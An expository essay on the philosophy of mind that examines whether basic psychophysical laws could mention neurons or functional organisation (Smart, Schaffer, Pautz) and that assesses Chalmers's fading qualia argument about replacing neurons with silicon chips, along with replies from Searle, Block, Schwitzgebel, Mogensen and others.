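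Smart (1959), in *Sensations and brain processes*, borrowed Feigl's phrase "nomological danglers" but applied it to the sensations, which the laws would connect to the physical world without making them part of it. He also objected to the physical side of the laws. A dualist might reply that electricity and magnetism were new too, from a Newtonian point of view. Smart agreed that physics would find new basic laws, but expected them to relate simple constituents, such as whatever particles physics then recognised. He could not believe in a basic law about a configuration of "perhaps billions of neurons", put together as though its main purpose were to be a complicated negative feedback mechanism. Such laws would be "like nothing so far known in science". We identify a feedback mechanism by its function, so Smart's disbelief extends to a law about functional organisation.

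Smart acknowledges that no experiment supports his case against dualism. He compares dualism with the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence can count against Gosse's theory, but we reject it because we would have to accept millions of facts without explanation. Smart thinks the same of "a large number of irreducible psychophysical laws". The comparison is a little unfair, because Gosse rejects a good explanation of fossils, whereas dualists claim that there is no good physical explanation of pain. But Smart rejects dualism only on the condition that there are no cogent arguments for it, which makes his conclusion much more modest than the comparison suggests.

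### Natural enough for physics, human enough for pain

Schaffer turns Smart's disbelief into an argument about what could fill the physical blank in a law of the form "whatever has P has experience E". Leaving out some bookkeeping, it runs as follows:

1. Whatever fills the blank must be natural enough for a basic law. It cannot be a higher-level property or a long list of dissimilar alternatives joined by "or".
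2. Whatever fills the blank must match human experience, so that it can explain why our pains go with the states of our brains.
3. Nothing meets both conditions.
4. So nothing can fill the blank, and there are no basic laws linking brain and experience.

A higher-level property, such as being alive or being a neuron, is one that a thing has because of how its parts are arranged.

In support of premise 1, Schaffer notes that many philosophers accept a stricter rule, that only fundamental properties can appear in fundamental laws. Even Newton's F = ma would break that rule, since acceleration is the second derivative of position and the force is a sum of component forces, so Schaffer asks for less. Physicists evidently allow a few derived quantities that have exact definitions and improve the equations, but they do not allow neurons. Schaffer's best evidence comes from quantum mechanics. In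 John von Neumann's version of the theory, the wave function evolves smoothly by Schrödinger's equation until somebody makes a measurement, and then it collapses. Most specialists now think that "measurement" does not belong in a basic law, and we would surely dismiss a proposal that the wave function collapses upon "the activation of the primary visual cortex". But "measurement" is also imprecise, which Schaffer counts as a separate fault, so the example does not show how much physicists would object to a higher-level property with an exact definition.

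Premise 2 excludes laws that are simple enough but about the wrong things. One example is a law that anything with unit negative charge is in pain. Charge is among the most basic properties in physics, but this law implies that electrons are in pain and doesn't explain why a person with a toothache is. Adding souls doesn't help, because the pain would then belong to a soul attached to an electron. A law linking pain to carbon, which some people think experience requires, has the same problem. Carbon is much simpler than a neuron, but pencils contain it too. A law that required carbon in the right arrangement would fit people better than pencils, but that arrangement is again a higher-level property.

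Premise 3 is a claim about the actual world. Basic physical properties belong to particles or, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, to the cosmos as a whole. Human beings are middle-sized, so none of these properties belongs to a brain in particular. If a law linked experience to a property of the whole cosmos, the cosmos would have the experience.

### Why a list of particle arrangements does not help

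A dualist could try to restate the neural law in terms of the particles that make up a brain, but the law would then list arrangements that have no interesting feature in common at the level of particles. Every term in it would belong to physics: whatever has particle arrangement 1, or arrangement 2, or arrangement 3, and so on, is in pain. The list would be long, because people in pain differ from one another in countless microscopic ways, and even one person's pain passes through a great many arrangements as ions drift about. The arrangements are all cases of C-fibre firing, but that is the property the list was supposed to replace.

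Schaffer gives two reasons for not counting such a list as a law, or at least not as a basic one. The first, from Jaegwon Kim, is that we rely on laws because the cases we have observed support the cases we haven't. If arrangement 1 has come with pain, that gives us no reason to expect pain from arrangement 2 when only the word "or" in the list connects them. The second draws on Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that won't go through a round hole. A list of the possible positions of the peg's atoms explains this poorly, because it leaves out what all such pegs have in common.

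Whether the law covers silicon depends on where its list of particle arrangements ends. A defender of the neural law ends it with the last arrangement that makes up a neuron. A defender of the role law also includes arrangements that make up chips, water pipes and the citizens of China with their radios. Schaffer thinks the list should include the pains of molluscs, Martians and machines, and observes that they only make the alternatives more varied. We can't justify an endpoint from facts about the particles alone. We have to appeal to neurons or organisation, so translating the law into particles has not removed the higher-level property.

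### Four ways out, and where each leaves the chips

Schaffer describes four escapes from the argument, and thinks that all of them cost the dualist plausibility.

A dualist can simply allow complex properties into basic laws. The neural law is then available again, but so are the role law and the mixed law, and the question about silicon is back where it was before Schaffer's argument. One thing does change. Someone who takes this escape can no longer dismiss a law requiring both organisation and living tissue on the ground that it is too complicated to be basic. It may still be more complicated than its rivals, but that is only a reason for preferring one of them. (Allowing a long list of alternatives instead leaves the problem of where the list stops.)

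Another response is to keep the law about electrons and attribute something like experiences to them. Further principles would then combine the experiences of many particles into one person's toothache. William Seager reluctantly accepted experience in the basic constituents of the world for much the same reason. Schaffer asks what sort of principles these combining principles are. If they are basic laws, they will have to mention enormously complicated patterns of particle experience, so the original difficulty arises again. If they are stronger than laws of nature and hold necessarily, it is hard to see why a materialist could not claim the same necessity for the step from brain to pain. In a version of the zombie argument, Philip Goff has pointed out that we can conceive of a being that feels nothing although its particles have all the experiences ours do.

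On this view there is experience in both a silicon chip brain and a pencil, because their electrons have the same charge as the electrons in a neuron. Whether the chip brain has a toothache depends on the combining principles, not on the law about electrons. It has one if those principles are sensitive to causal organisation, but not if they are sensitive to how particles are arranged in living cells.

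We could instead split the long list into separate laws, an escape Schaffer calls gimmicky: whatever has arrangement 1 is in pain, whatever has arrangement 2 is in pain, and so on. None of these laws contains an "or" or mentions neurons. But there are now a vast number of basic laws, and arrangements 1 and 2 are unrelated except that they happen to have the same effect.

If the law links pain to a neural state, whether any law also covers chips is a brute fact, and a separate one for each arrangement of particles that a chip brain could be in. Pain in one chip brain would be no evidence about another with an atom out of place. A partly replaced brain would need further laws for every stage of its replacement. Its owner might lose all pain at the four-hundredth chip and regain it at the next, for no reason. Organisational invariance could still be true, but only as a huge coincidence among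 independent laws.

Separate laws, each linking one exact arrangement of particles to pain, would not let us predict pain even in human beings. When you next have toothache, your particles will almost certainly be in an arrangement that has never occurred before, so no law about past arrangements will apply. Yet nobody really doubts that the tooth will hurt. A dualist who shares this confidence has to think that the separate laws follow a pattern, perhaps that they all concern neurons or all concern a certain organisation. But then the pattern supports the prediction, which makes it a much better candidate for the law than any of the separate laws.

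The dualist's remaining option is to change the physics. The physicist John Wheeler suggested that the physical world ultimately consists of information ("it from bit"). If so, a basic law could mention information, as Chalmers's double-aspect view requires. To apply this to human beings, the dualist also needs to say which informational property goes with pain, and integrated information theory offers an account. Its early versions give each experience a complicated shape in an abstract space. Suppose the shape for pain is a pyramid. Schaffer replies that the basic items in Wheeler's physics would be single bits. The pyramid is an abstract feature of a large system of bits, and many different systems could have it, so it is no better suited to a basic law than C-fibre firing is. He cites Seager, who said of laws about function that one might as well declare "being a telephone" a fundamental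 feature of the world.

Chips handle information as readily as neurons do, but whether a law linking pain to an informational property would extend to silicon depends on the property. Under Chalmers's double-aspect law, systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, whereas integrated information theory allows a brain built from chips to differ in experience from a simulated one.

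David Bourget has offered a dualism without laws, which he calls the random theory, mainly to show that such a view is possible. As Schaffer describes it, the first time a physical property appears anywhere in the universe, chance pairs it with some experience (within certain constraints), and the pairing then lasts for ever. If the activity of the first chip brain counted as a new physical property, chance would determine its experience, and every later chip brain of the same type would have the same one. If the relevant property were instead the brain's organisation, human brains would have fixed the pairing long ago. Schaffer objects that, without a law, nothing explains why the pairings last, and that seems right. A pairing that always holds, and that we can rely on in new cases, is hard to distinguish from a law.

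### Too many laws for a T-shirt

Chalmers says that physicists are looking for basic laws simple enough to print on a T-shirt, and that we should expect the same of a theory of consciousness. But there may be no short way to state all the laws linking brain and experience together.

This argument is easy to confuse with Schaffer's, but the two are independent. If pain were the only experience in the universe, the only law required would be a short one, "Whatever has C-fibre firing is in pain". Schaffer would still object that it was about the wrong kind of property. He would have no such objection to laws that mention only charges and masses, however many there were.

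Smell shows how the problem arises. A dualist would like a single formula that takes each pattern of activity in the olfactory cortex to its smell. The formula might map a space of these patterns, arranged by similarity, onto a similar space of smells. Something like this looks feasible for colour, where the experiences fit into three dimensions. But Pautz doubts that smells have a single, objectively correct ordering that would settle, for example, whether coffee smells more like toast or burnt rubber. If there are several equally good ways of arranging smells, it is unclear which one the law should use. At worst, each smell would need its own law.

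Robert Adams, whose 1987 essay is the source of the worry, thought it hopeless to put all the senses into one space. He said that the taste of anise surely does not fall between blue and the smell of hydrogen sulphide. If so, each sense needs its own formula, even if a single formula works within each one, which agrees with Broad's estimate of at least one law for each kind of quality. Pautz thinks the best a dualist can hope for is a handful of laws, one for pain, one for smell, one for colour and so on.

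The length of each law also matters. "Neural pattern" is not a term of basic physics. If basic laws must use only the vocabulary of basic physics, the short formula for smell has to spell out every pattern in terms of particles, and it is no longer short. Here the T-shirt problem does depend on the worry about higher-level properties. Both problems also bear on the proposal to assign a separate law to each particle arrangement, which satisfies Schaffer's ban on higher-level properties but makes the list of laws as long as possible.

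### How much the objection rests on

Pautz questions the claim that a basic law cannot mention a complex state. He imagines a world where a basic law dictates that any system reaching a certain complex organisation is annihilated. This world is peculiar but seems possible. In an earlier draft of the paper, Pautz also quotes Jerry Fodor, who suggested that it might be a basic law that the right neurons, put together in the right way, produce a conscious subject. The claim must therefore be that our world happens to contain no such laws. The only evidence Pautz finds for this is Smart's presumption that nature is simple and uniform.

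Such a presumption can be good, and it is why we ignore Gosse. But other considerations can outweigh it, and dualists believe that the arguments about Mary and zombies already do. Anyone persuaded by those arguments accepts that experience is an exception in nature, and will not be very surprised if its laws are exceptional too. Von Neumann's collapse law doesn't change this much. Critics were able to drop "measurement" partly because they had other ways to interpret quantum mechanics, but dualists do not think there is another way to explain pain.

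Aranyosi tries to offer more than a presumption. He argues that if a zombie world is conceivable, so are infinitely many worlds that match ours physically but in which experiences are distributed differently, mostly at random. If we treat all these worlds as equally likely, the chance that ours is one of the orderly ones is close to nil. But we can also conceive of infinitely many worlds in which gravity stops working next Tuesday, and nobody infers from this that there is no law of gravity. Aranyosi would presumably answer that we can all observe falling bodies, whereas nobody can observe anyone else's pain. That difference is real, but relying on it makes his argument a version of the old problem of how we know about other minds, which does not depend on the brain having billions of neurons.

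Schaffer's case also depends on his offering a better alternative. On his view, ground physicalism, pain is distinct from any brain state but is not fundamental, because brain states *ground* it. Philosophers usually explain grounding by example. The fact that a piece of cheese is perforated grounds the fact that there is a hole in it, and your body's chemistry grounds your being alive. Grounding holds necessarily, so zombies are impossible on this view. Grounding also regularly connects one higher level with another, so Schaffer thinks a grounding principle can mention neurons and still escape the argument.

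Pautz compares dualism with ground physicalism, Schaffer's view. The dualist holds that a given firing rate in the pain matrix determines, by a law of nature, a pain of a certain intensity. The ground physicalist holds that the same firing rate grounds a pain of the same intensity. Both use the same formula to link firing rate to intensity, and the same goes for smell and colour. Pautz replaces the two connecting terms with nonsense words, so that the dualist says brain states "bling" experiences and Schaffer says they "zing" them. Both theories need the same number of basic principles, and the principles are equally complicated. Pautz also imagines a maverick who claims that the first state of the universe grounds all the later ones, where everybody else thinks it leads to them by laws of nature. The maverick needs one principle for every dynamical law, so nobody would think that physics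 had become simpler.

Schaffer more or less agrees about the T-shirt problem and admits that it is serious for his own view too. He maintains that his view does better on higher-level properties, and invites critics to find a plausible restriction on grounding principles that his would break. Pautz replies that his principles would not be uniform. A few general principles would cover grounding in the rest of nature, such as the principle that whenever some things exist, so does a whole that they make up. Experience would still need its own list of principles, which would apply only to brains of a certain complexity. Smart made much the same complaint about dualism. Pautz seems to have the stronger argument. Permission to mention neurons helps Schaffer only if grounding is a different kind of connection from a law of nature, but on his account we discover both by observation and can conceive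 of both failing.

The identity theory is the form of materialism that avoids these problems. It holds that pain *is* the firing, so there is nothing for a further law to connect. Pautz agrees that this theory would give us the simplest picture of the world, but he leans against it because he thinks the qualities we experience cannot be states of neurons. Dualists think so too, so they are unlikely to adopt the theory for its simplicity alone.

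### Neurons or organisation?

These objections apply to the role law as well as to laws about neurons, because the functional organisation of a human brain is just as much a higher-level property as C-fibre firing. Schaffer thinks the correlates of experience are functional and Pautz thinks neuroscience favours neural ones, but both say their arguments hold in either case.

Which law is less unnatural depends on what one counts. If we dislike long lists of dissimilar alternatives, the neural law is better, because the role law covers a greater variety of physical things. Two human brains in pain are more alike than a brain and a set of water pipes are. The role law may be better if we dislike long descriptions, since it refers only to parts, states and what depends on what, while the neural law also needs a definition of a neuron in the language of physics. This advantage is probably small,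 because either description would have to cover billions of parts. The mixed law needs both descriptions in full, though it covers no greater variety of things than the neural law does.

Once we have settled on a law, simplicity bears on whether a chip brain feels pain, but it supports whichever law we started with. If the neural law is true, pain in a chip brain would require a second basic law, which we should not add without a reason. If the role law is true, the chip brain is already in pain, and excluding it would require an extra clause in the law.

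## Replacing neurons with chips one at a time

In his best-known argument for organisational invariance, Chalmers imagines a long series of brains between an ordinary human brain and one made entirely of chips. Each has one more neuron replaced by a chip than the last. He asks what would happen to experience along the series.

The idea predates Chalmers. In a 1980 reply to Searle, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing the cells of a speaker's brain. He thought that, on Searle's view, the speaker would go on talking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by the words. Steven Savitt also discussed replacement, and Tom Cuda used it in 1985 to argue against "neural chauvinism", the view that only neurons will do. In Arnold Zuboff's short story "The Story of a Brain" (1981), scientists instead take a brain apart and use devices to keep the scattered neurons firing as they would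 have. Chalmers credits several of these predecessors and turns the idea into an argument by elimination, known as the fading qualia argument.

### From a spectator to a chip brain

Chalmers pictures himself at a basketball game. The crowd is loud, the players wear bright red and yellow, the air smells of junk food, and he has a throbbing headache. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a chip brain in the same situation, a functional isomorph of the spectator, has no experience at all.
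2. Between the two there could be a series of systems. In the first, a chip does the work of one neuron. In the second, chips do the work of two neighbouring neurons, and so on until no neurons remain. Every system in the series is a functional isomorph of the spectator.
3. Experience is rich at one end of the series and absent at the other. So it either stops suddenly at some point or fades through intermediate stages.
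4. It does not stop suddenly, since that would take a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know.
5. It does not fade, since some system in the middle would then be conscious, rational and completely wrong about its own experience.
6. So the supposition in step 1 is false, and the chip brain has experience.

The argument compares separate possible systems, so it does not require anyone to undergo surgery. Many people nevertheless find it easier to picture one patient whose neurons are replaced with chips over time.

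If experience stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron could take someone from vividly experiencing a basketball game to experiencing nothing. Swapping that neuron for its chip and back again would switch the whole field of experience off and on. Chalmers finds any particular cut-off arbitrary, whether 50 per cent of the neurons remain or 25. We could also replace the decisive neuron a few molecules at a time, and then one of those small replacements would end all experience.

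Fading seems more natural than sudden loss, so Chalmers examines a system about halfway through the replacement, which he calls Joe. Where the spectator sees bright red, Joe sees a faint pink, and some shades of red that look different to the spectator look the same to Joe. (If all such distinctions lasted until the end and then vanished together, that would be another sudden loss.) The crowd sounds to Joe like a distant rumble, and the headache is the mildest twinge. Yet Joe exclaims about the bright uniforms, complains about the noise and can sort the shades of red as well as anybody. If beliefs depend only on functional organisation, Joe also believes that he is seeing bright red.

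Some neural laws would produce this result. Pautz describes a law in which the firing rate in the brain's pain regions fixes the intensity of a pain by a linear formula. If only firing by neurons counts, and chips replace half of the neurons in those regions, the rate drops by about half and the pain weakens in proportion. The person still complains as loudly as before, because each chip sends the same signals that its neuron would have sent.

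Experience fades as we fall asleep, and it is presumably fainter in simpler animals. In such cases function declines along with experience. A drowsy person does not think that he is wide awake and having intense experiences, and a dog with poorer colour experience is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe's experience, however, has faded without any decline in his function.

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that Joe's experience might have the same quality as the spectator's and differ only in quantity, just as there is more pain when more people are in pain. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, replies that we still need to know what happens at the end of the series. If the quality survives every reduction in quantity, the chip brain is conscious. If it disappears only at the final step, experience stops suddenly after all.

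Chalmers denies that his argument relies on the puzzle of the heap, in which we remove one grain of sand at a time and conclude that a single grain is still a heap. That reasoning ignores borderline cases. Chalmers allows that there may be a continuum between full experience and none, but he has a separate reason for thinking that nobody could be in the middle of it. Mogensen thinks vagueness still offers a way to resist the argument, since it may be indeterminate whether Joe has any experience at all. The section after next covers this reply, along with laws that require living tissue.

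### How wrong a rational subject can be

Step 5 depends on Chalmers's claim that "conscious beings are generally capable of forming accurate judgments about their experience", so long as they are neither distracted nor irrational. He generalises from the cases we know, and concludes that mistakes like Joe's are very unlikely in our world, not that they are inconceivable.

The claim concerns only conscious beings. Under the supposition in step 1, the chip brain is also wrong when it says it sees bright red, but Chalmers finds this much less strange because "there is nobody in there to be wrong". Joe is conscious and has a pink experience, but he cannot find out that it is pink.

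People do make large mistakes about their experience. Some say they experience the whole of a scene in detail, together with background sounds and the pressure of their shoes. Others say they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. At least one group is badly wrong, unless their experiences really are that different or they mean different things by "experience". But the disagreement is mostly about what lies outside attention, which is hard to check because checking brings it into attention. Joe, by contrast, is looking straight at a red shirt and thinking about its colour. He is also mistaken about all his senses at once, and no amount of care would correct the mistake.

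Ordinary errors therefore make Joe's error somewhat less incredible, but they are not a close parallel. A more serious difficulty is that the evidence for the generalisation that rational people are good judges of their experience comes entirely from creatures whose brains consist of living cells. In those creatures, healthy functioning and intact neurons always occur together, so we have never observed introspection in a creature that kept the functioning after losing the neurons. A defender of the neural law can accept the generalisation and add that it holds because people's neurons are in place.

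Chalmers would object that such a law separates thought from experience more than we have reason to expect. But a dualist already holds that the two are distinct and that only the psychophysical laws make them correspond. If those laws mention neurons, Joe's experience stops matching his thoughts once chips replace his neurons, even if nothing in his head malfunctions. It is fair to ask whether this would be an ugly way for nature to be arranged, but that is again a question about which laws are simpler.

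### Searle's patient

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagines a patient whose conscious experience shrinks as surgeons replace his neurons with chips. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, the patient realises he can see nothing and wants to cry out that he is going blind. Instead, he hears his own voice say, beyond his control, that there is a red object in front of him. If the surgeons replace every neuron, his experience disappears but his behaviour never changes.

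If this could happen, step 5 would fail. Experience could fade without leaving a rational subject deluded, because the patient would know what was happening but be unable to tell anyone.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support this knowledge. To realise that he is going blind, the patient needs a new belief, and he also has a new desire to cry out and is amazed. But his remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would do in an ordinary brain, where they would help to support thoughts about a red object or a basketball game. Searle would hardly say that the chips support the new belief, since he doubts that they can support any mental state. So the new belief cannot arise unless neurons and silicon interact in some magical way that never shows up in the processing.

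Chalmers can just about imagine that replacing neurons with silicon might turn some red experiences blue. It is much harder to believe that it would change beliefs, turning the thought "Nice basketball game" into the thought that one is trapped in a horror film, when every component still responds to its neighbours as before. A rule that assigned contentment to an organisation made of neurons and dismay to the same organisation made partly of chips would be, in his words, "arbitrary and capricious".

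A property dualist like the Chalmers of 1996 probably must accept this reply if belief, unlike experience, is a functional matter. In that case, two functional isomorphs have the same beliefs, so Joe believes whatever the spectator believes.

Chalmers makes an exception for "a dualist of a very strong variety", who thinks that beliefs belong to a soul. On this view, the belief does not have to be realised in the neurons, and the rule that produces it need not be arbitrary. Suppose that a law ties the soul's experiences to neural activity. As chips replace the neurons, the soul's sight grows dim, and the soul notices and is alarmed, as any sensible subject would be. The failing sight causes the alarm, so no law has to link silicon with alarm.

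The soul must then do a good deal of thinking by itself. To be amazed, it has to remember how bright the reds used to be and notice that they have changed. But brain injuries can destroy memories and disturb judgement, which suggests that even a soul would rely on the brain to remember and judge. In Searle's patient, the brain's part in remembering and judging continues exactly as it would have without the chips.

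Searle's patient, who notices his sight failing but cannot say so, raises a further difficulty for dualists. People who notice that their sight is failing usually mention it. If they do so because the soul's alarm can affect speech, the patient should be able to cry out, and the system no longer behaves as a functional isomorph. If the soul's alarm can never affect speech, then what people notice never controls what they say, and the patient is unusual only because his words no longer match his experience. Few people who believe in souls would want to accept this second view, though it allows a dualist to keep Searle's silent patient.

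Some dualists think that a belief about an experience can contain the experience itself, which allows a compromise. On this view, when Joe thinks "I am having *this* experience", the word "this" picks out a pale pink, and his thought is true. But he also thinks that the experience is a bright red, like the ones he has always had at basketball games. That thought relies on his memory and his concept of red, which both work as they do in the spectator, so he is still wrong and, unlike Searle's patient, is not amazed.

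### Whether Joe is impaired

Chalmers limits his claim to subjects whose cognitive mechanisms work properly, and says that Joe's do because Joe is a functional isomorph of a healthy person. Ned Block disputes this in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). As Mogensen explains the objection, the processes Joe uses to introspect are misfiring completely, which on a natural reading is a pathology. Chalmers can deny that it counts as one only by assuming that anything with a healthy person's functional organisation is healthy. Since the dispute is over whether functional organisation settles everything that matters to experience, he can't assume that it settles whether someone is impaired in judging experience.

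The objection creates a problem for Chalmers on either of two definitions of "impaired". If a subject is impaired only when its functional organisation is faulty, then Joe is unimpaired, but we have no evidence about how well introspection works in subjects who lack half their neurons. If a subject is also impaired when its judgements no longer match its experience for some other reason, then evidence from ordinary life supports the claim that unimpaired subjects are reliable, but Joe may not be one of them.

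Mogensen agrees that the argument needs a firmer account of introspection. He also thinks that something bizarre is happening to Joe, and would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument. That seems reasonable, because Block has shown only that Chalmers is not entitled to one description of Joe, not that people like Joe could exist.

Some real patients are as wrong about their sight as Joe is. People with Anton syndrome have gone blind, usually because of damage to the visual cortex, but insist that they can see. They may describe a room they have never seen and blame the lighting when they walk into the furniture. Block has also pointed to patients who deny that one side of their body is paralysed.

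Chalmers answers that these patients are not fully rational. Once the mechanisms that form beliefs are damaged, he says, "anything goes", and a patient might just as easily believe that he is Napoleon. The patients make up explanations and resist plain evidence, but Joe does neither. He talks sensibly, his beliefs support one another as well as anyone's, and a psychiatrist would find nothing wrong with him.

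The comparison is closest if the chips first replace all the neurons that deal with vision and leave the rest alone. One might then expect Joe to hear the crowd and smell the food as vividly as ever, but to see nothing while insisting that he sees the game. Mogensen says Chalmers needs to explain why this is much harder to accept than Anton syndrome, which actually occurs.

Part of the explanation is that other people can discover an Anton patient's mistake. The patient is wrong about what is in the room as well as about the experience, and damage to the cortex causes both errors. Joe catches a ball thrown to him and reads the scoreboard correctly, which supports Chalmers's claim that he does not have Anton syndrome or anything much like it. Still, the syndrome suggests that people can sincerely believe they see without having any visual experience. It does not quite prove this, since some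 patients may be mistaking visual imagery for sight. If processes that do not involve visual experience can produce this belief, it is easier to understand how Joe's chips could sustain it in him.

### The audience problem

David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel raise another objection, which they first made to Susan Schneider's proposed test for machine consciousness. In that test, a person replaces parts of their brain with chips and checks whether any experience has gone missing. Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that anyone who needs the test already suspects that silicon cannot support experience, and so has reason to distrust the report of someone whose brain is partly silicon.

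Schwitzgebel (2024) applies the complaint to Chalmers in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. The fading qualia argument is meant for people who are undecided about whether the chip brain has experiences. These people do not take the chip brain's word for it when it says it sees vivid red, since they would then need no argument. Yet the argument requires them to be confident that a system earlier in the series, with almost as many chips, could not be badly wrong when it says the same thing.

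Suppose that replacing every neuron in a brain takes a million chips, that a faint trace of experience remains at the 590,000th chip, and that it has gone by the 600,000th. The undecided reader distrusts what the system with 600,000 chips reports about its experience, and has to decide whether to trust the system with 590,000. We could start from the ordinary person, whose introspection we trust, and extend that trust along the series, or start from the full chip brain, whose reports we don't trust, and extend the distrust back. Schwitzgebel finds nothing in the argument that settles which to do or how far to go.

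He adds a deliberately crude model to show why a mistake would be unsurprising. In the model, introspection takes place in one module of the brain. The module sends a query to the visual areas at the back of the brain to check whether an experience of red is under way, and bases its judgement on the signal that returns. If chips replace the visual areas and the module stays as it was, the chips will by hypothesis send the same signal the neurons would have sent. The module will therefore report an experience of red even if the experience has gone. Real introspection is surely less tidy, but any process that relies on signals from elsewhere would have the same weakness.

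Insisting that genuine introspection can never be mistaken does not help. If that is true and the chip brain feels nothing, then what it says about red is not introspection. The undecided reader must then work out whether Joe is introspecting or only producing words that sound like it, and that question is no easier to answer.

Chalmers can partly reply that his claim is about conscious subjects. Joe is conscious and the chip brain is supposed not to be, so there is a principled reason to expect more accurate judgements from Joe. But it is hard to see how Joe's faint experience could make his judgements accurate, because the same signals shape the judgements of the spectator, Joe and the chip brain. If those signals lead to a false judgement when experience is absent, adding a faint experience of pink will not correct it.

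The audience problem does not make Joe's predicament any more likely. Schwitzgebel accepts that it would be more elegant if the spectator, Joe and the chip brain were all conscious and all correct about their experience, and that the series shows how inelegant the alternatives are. But he argues that the undecided reader is wondering whether nature might be inelegant in just this respect. Schwitzgebel shares something like Chalmers's conclusion, for an unrelated reason. There are probably many intelligent alien species with very different bodies, and he thinks it would be remarkably lucky if humans were among the few that had the right material for consciousness.

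### Whether experience could stop suddenly

An abrupt end to experience avoids all these worries about introspection. The subject has full experience and reports it correctly until the critical neuron is replaced, and after that there is no subject who could be wrong. A field of experience that blinks on and off may also be less strange than it sounds. Mogensen points to a live hypothesis that ordinary experience consists of separate frames with gaps between them. We would not notice the gaps because there would be no subject during them.

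Chalmers's main objection to experience ending abruptly is that it would require a discontinuous law, whereas in every fundamental law known so far, he says, one magnitude depends continuously on another. He anticipated the reply that in some physical systems a tiny cause has a large effect, and answered that the dependence in these systems is still continuous. The large effect passes through intermediate values, so experience that depended on the brain in this way would still fade.

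Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, think that this overlooks how such systems behave over time. A system with continuous dynamics usually spends most of its time near a stable state, one to which it returns after a small disturbance. The stable states themselves can change abruptly when something else changes by the smallest amount. Their illustration is the equation

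dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here H is the vividness of a person's experience, with 0 for no experience, and dH/dt is the rate at which the vividness is changing. L goes up or down with the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative numbers. The vividness stays steady wherever the right-hand side equals zero. This happens when H = 0, and also when L + H² − H⁴ = 0, which we can solve for H²:

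H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2

The plus sign gives a stable level of vividness. For negative values of L, the minus sign gives an unstable one, from which the vividness moves away in one direction or the other, and H = 0 is stable too. As the number of neurons falls, the stable level above zero changes like this:

| L | Stable vividness above zero |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
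| −0.24 | 0.77 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | none |

At L = −0.25, the square root is zero and H is the square root of one half, or about 0.71. (At exactly this point, the system returns to that level if H is pushed above it, but not if H is pushed below it.) For any lower value of L, the formula contains the square root of a negative number, so the only steady level of vividness is H = 0. Sebastián and Martínez conclude that experience suddenly disappears, even though the equation is continuous.

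Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and say only that we should not assume otherwise. He also points out that H passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 without jumping. We cannot call the fall quick or slow without knowing how the equation's unit of time compares with a second. Only the stability of a given level changes abruptly, and stability is arguably not a magnitude. So the example does not conflict with Chalmers's claim that magnitudes depend on one another continuously.

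The equation supports Mogensen about speed. If L drops below −0.25 by a very small amount ε, the vividness takes roughly π/√ε units of time to leave the region around 0.71. That is about 314 units for an ε of 0.0001, and over 3,000 for an ε of a millionth. Replacing one neuron among billions would be a very small step, so the experience would linger for a long time. Meanwhile, the subject is conscious and reports no change, though their experience is growing dimmer. This was already true before the fall began, because the stable vividness had dropped from 1.00 to 0.71. The model therefore includes a subject like Joe for at least part of the replacement process.

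Mogensen rejects the suggestion that experience exists only while its vividness is at a stable level, which would make experience end at a definite point. He argues that any vividness above zero implies some experience, whether or not the level is stable. He also doubts that there is another variable whose stability could matter to consciousness in this way and could be lost through a replacement that leaves functional organisation intact.

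The equation also has a consequence for dualism. When L is −0.20, a vividness of 0.85 and a vividness of 0 are both stable. Someone who had lost all experience at −0.26, and then got enough neurons back to reach −0.20, would still feel nothing. Experience would not recover until L rose above zero. That removes the oddity of switching experience on and off with a single neuron. But two people could have exactly similar brains at the same moment, one with vivid experience and one with none, because of their different pasts. A psychophysical law of the form "whatever has P has experience E" could not describe this if P is the present state of the brain. The law would also have to refer to the subject's past experience.

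Mogensen defends sudden loss in another way. Suppose that someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time, until the page is blank. The writing grows fainter, but as long as there is a sentence, it describes the socks as bright yellow. Experiences also represent things, such as a yellow shirt on a basketball player. Perhaps Joe's experience is a degraded vehicle that still represents the shirt as bright yellow. People examine their experiences largely by examining what the experiences present to them, so it would not be surprising if Joe failed to notice the degradation. One more chip might then leave no vehicle at all, and the bright yellow would suddenly disappear.

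This makes an abrupt end intelligible, but it suits materialists better than dualists. If an experience *is* a pattern of brain activity, as materialists of this kind think, the pattern corresponds to the faint writing. For a dualist, an experience is what it is like for the subject, and it is hard to see how that could degrade and still be just like the original. A dualist could say that only the brain state degrades, but then the law has to keep producing a full experience from a worsening brain state until some exact point, where it produces nothing. This is the break that Chalmers objected to.

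### What follows if the premises hold

If Chalmers is right about both sudden loss and fading, the neural law and the mixed law cannot be the whole truth. Neurons may well be sufficient for experience, but so is anything that can take over their roles one by one. Chalmers runs the series again with tiny people in place of the chips, which leads to something very like Block's nation of China. He then has each person take over the work of more neurons, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until a single clerk does all the work. He accepts that this system has experiences, though the clerk does not share them, as long as the original causal organisation survives among the marks on paper. A simulated brain is much like this system, with a processor in place of the clerk and memory in place of the paper, so the argument would cover it too, provided the simulation really has that organisation.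 Some readers will take these results as discoveries, and others as signs that a premise is false.

The conclusion is weaker than organisational invariance because it says that the chip brain has experience, but not which experience it has. If the chip brain saw blue where the spectator sees red, the systems in between might see purples. They would still tell apart whatever they claimed to tell apart, and their intense experiences would still be intense, so none would be wrong in the way Joe is. To rule out such differences, Chalmers uses a second thought experiment, in which a switch connects a brain to either a neural circuit or a chip.

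The argument also supports invariance only as a law of nature. As Sebastián explains in *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, the series shows at most that *if* a certain organisation comes with an experience in one system, it comes with that experience in others. We know only from the actual world that the organisation comes with experience in anybody.

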